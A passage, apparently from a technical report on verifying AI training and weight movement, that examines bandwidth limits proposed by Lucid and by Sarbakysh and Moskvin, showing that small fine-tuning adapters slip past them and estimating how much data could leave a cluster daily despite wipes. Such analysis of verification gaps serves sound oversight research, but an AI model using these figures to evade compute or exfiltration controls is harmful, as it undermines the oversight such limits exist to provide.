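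Neither limit prevents small changes. Lucid excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod from its claims, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their limit can't distinguish one model from another. A 66 MB adapter takes 66 seconds to cross a 1 MB per second link and about half a second to cross a 1-gigabit link. Wiping the machines every day would add some protection, because the prover would have to send out any trained weights before each wipe or lose them. It could save at most 86 GB a day at 1 MB per second, which is less than the 140 GB model, but almost 11 TB a day under Lucid's limit.
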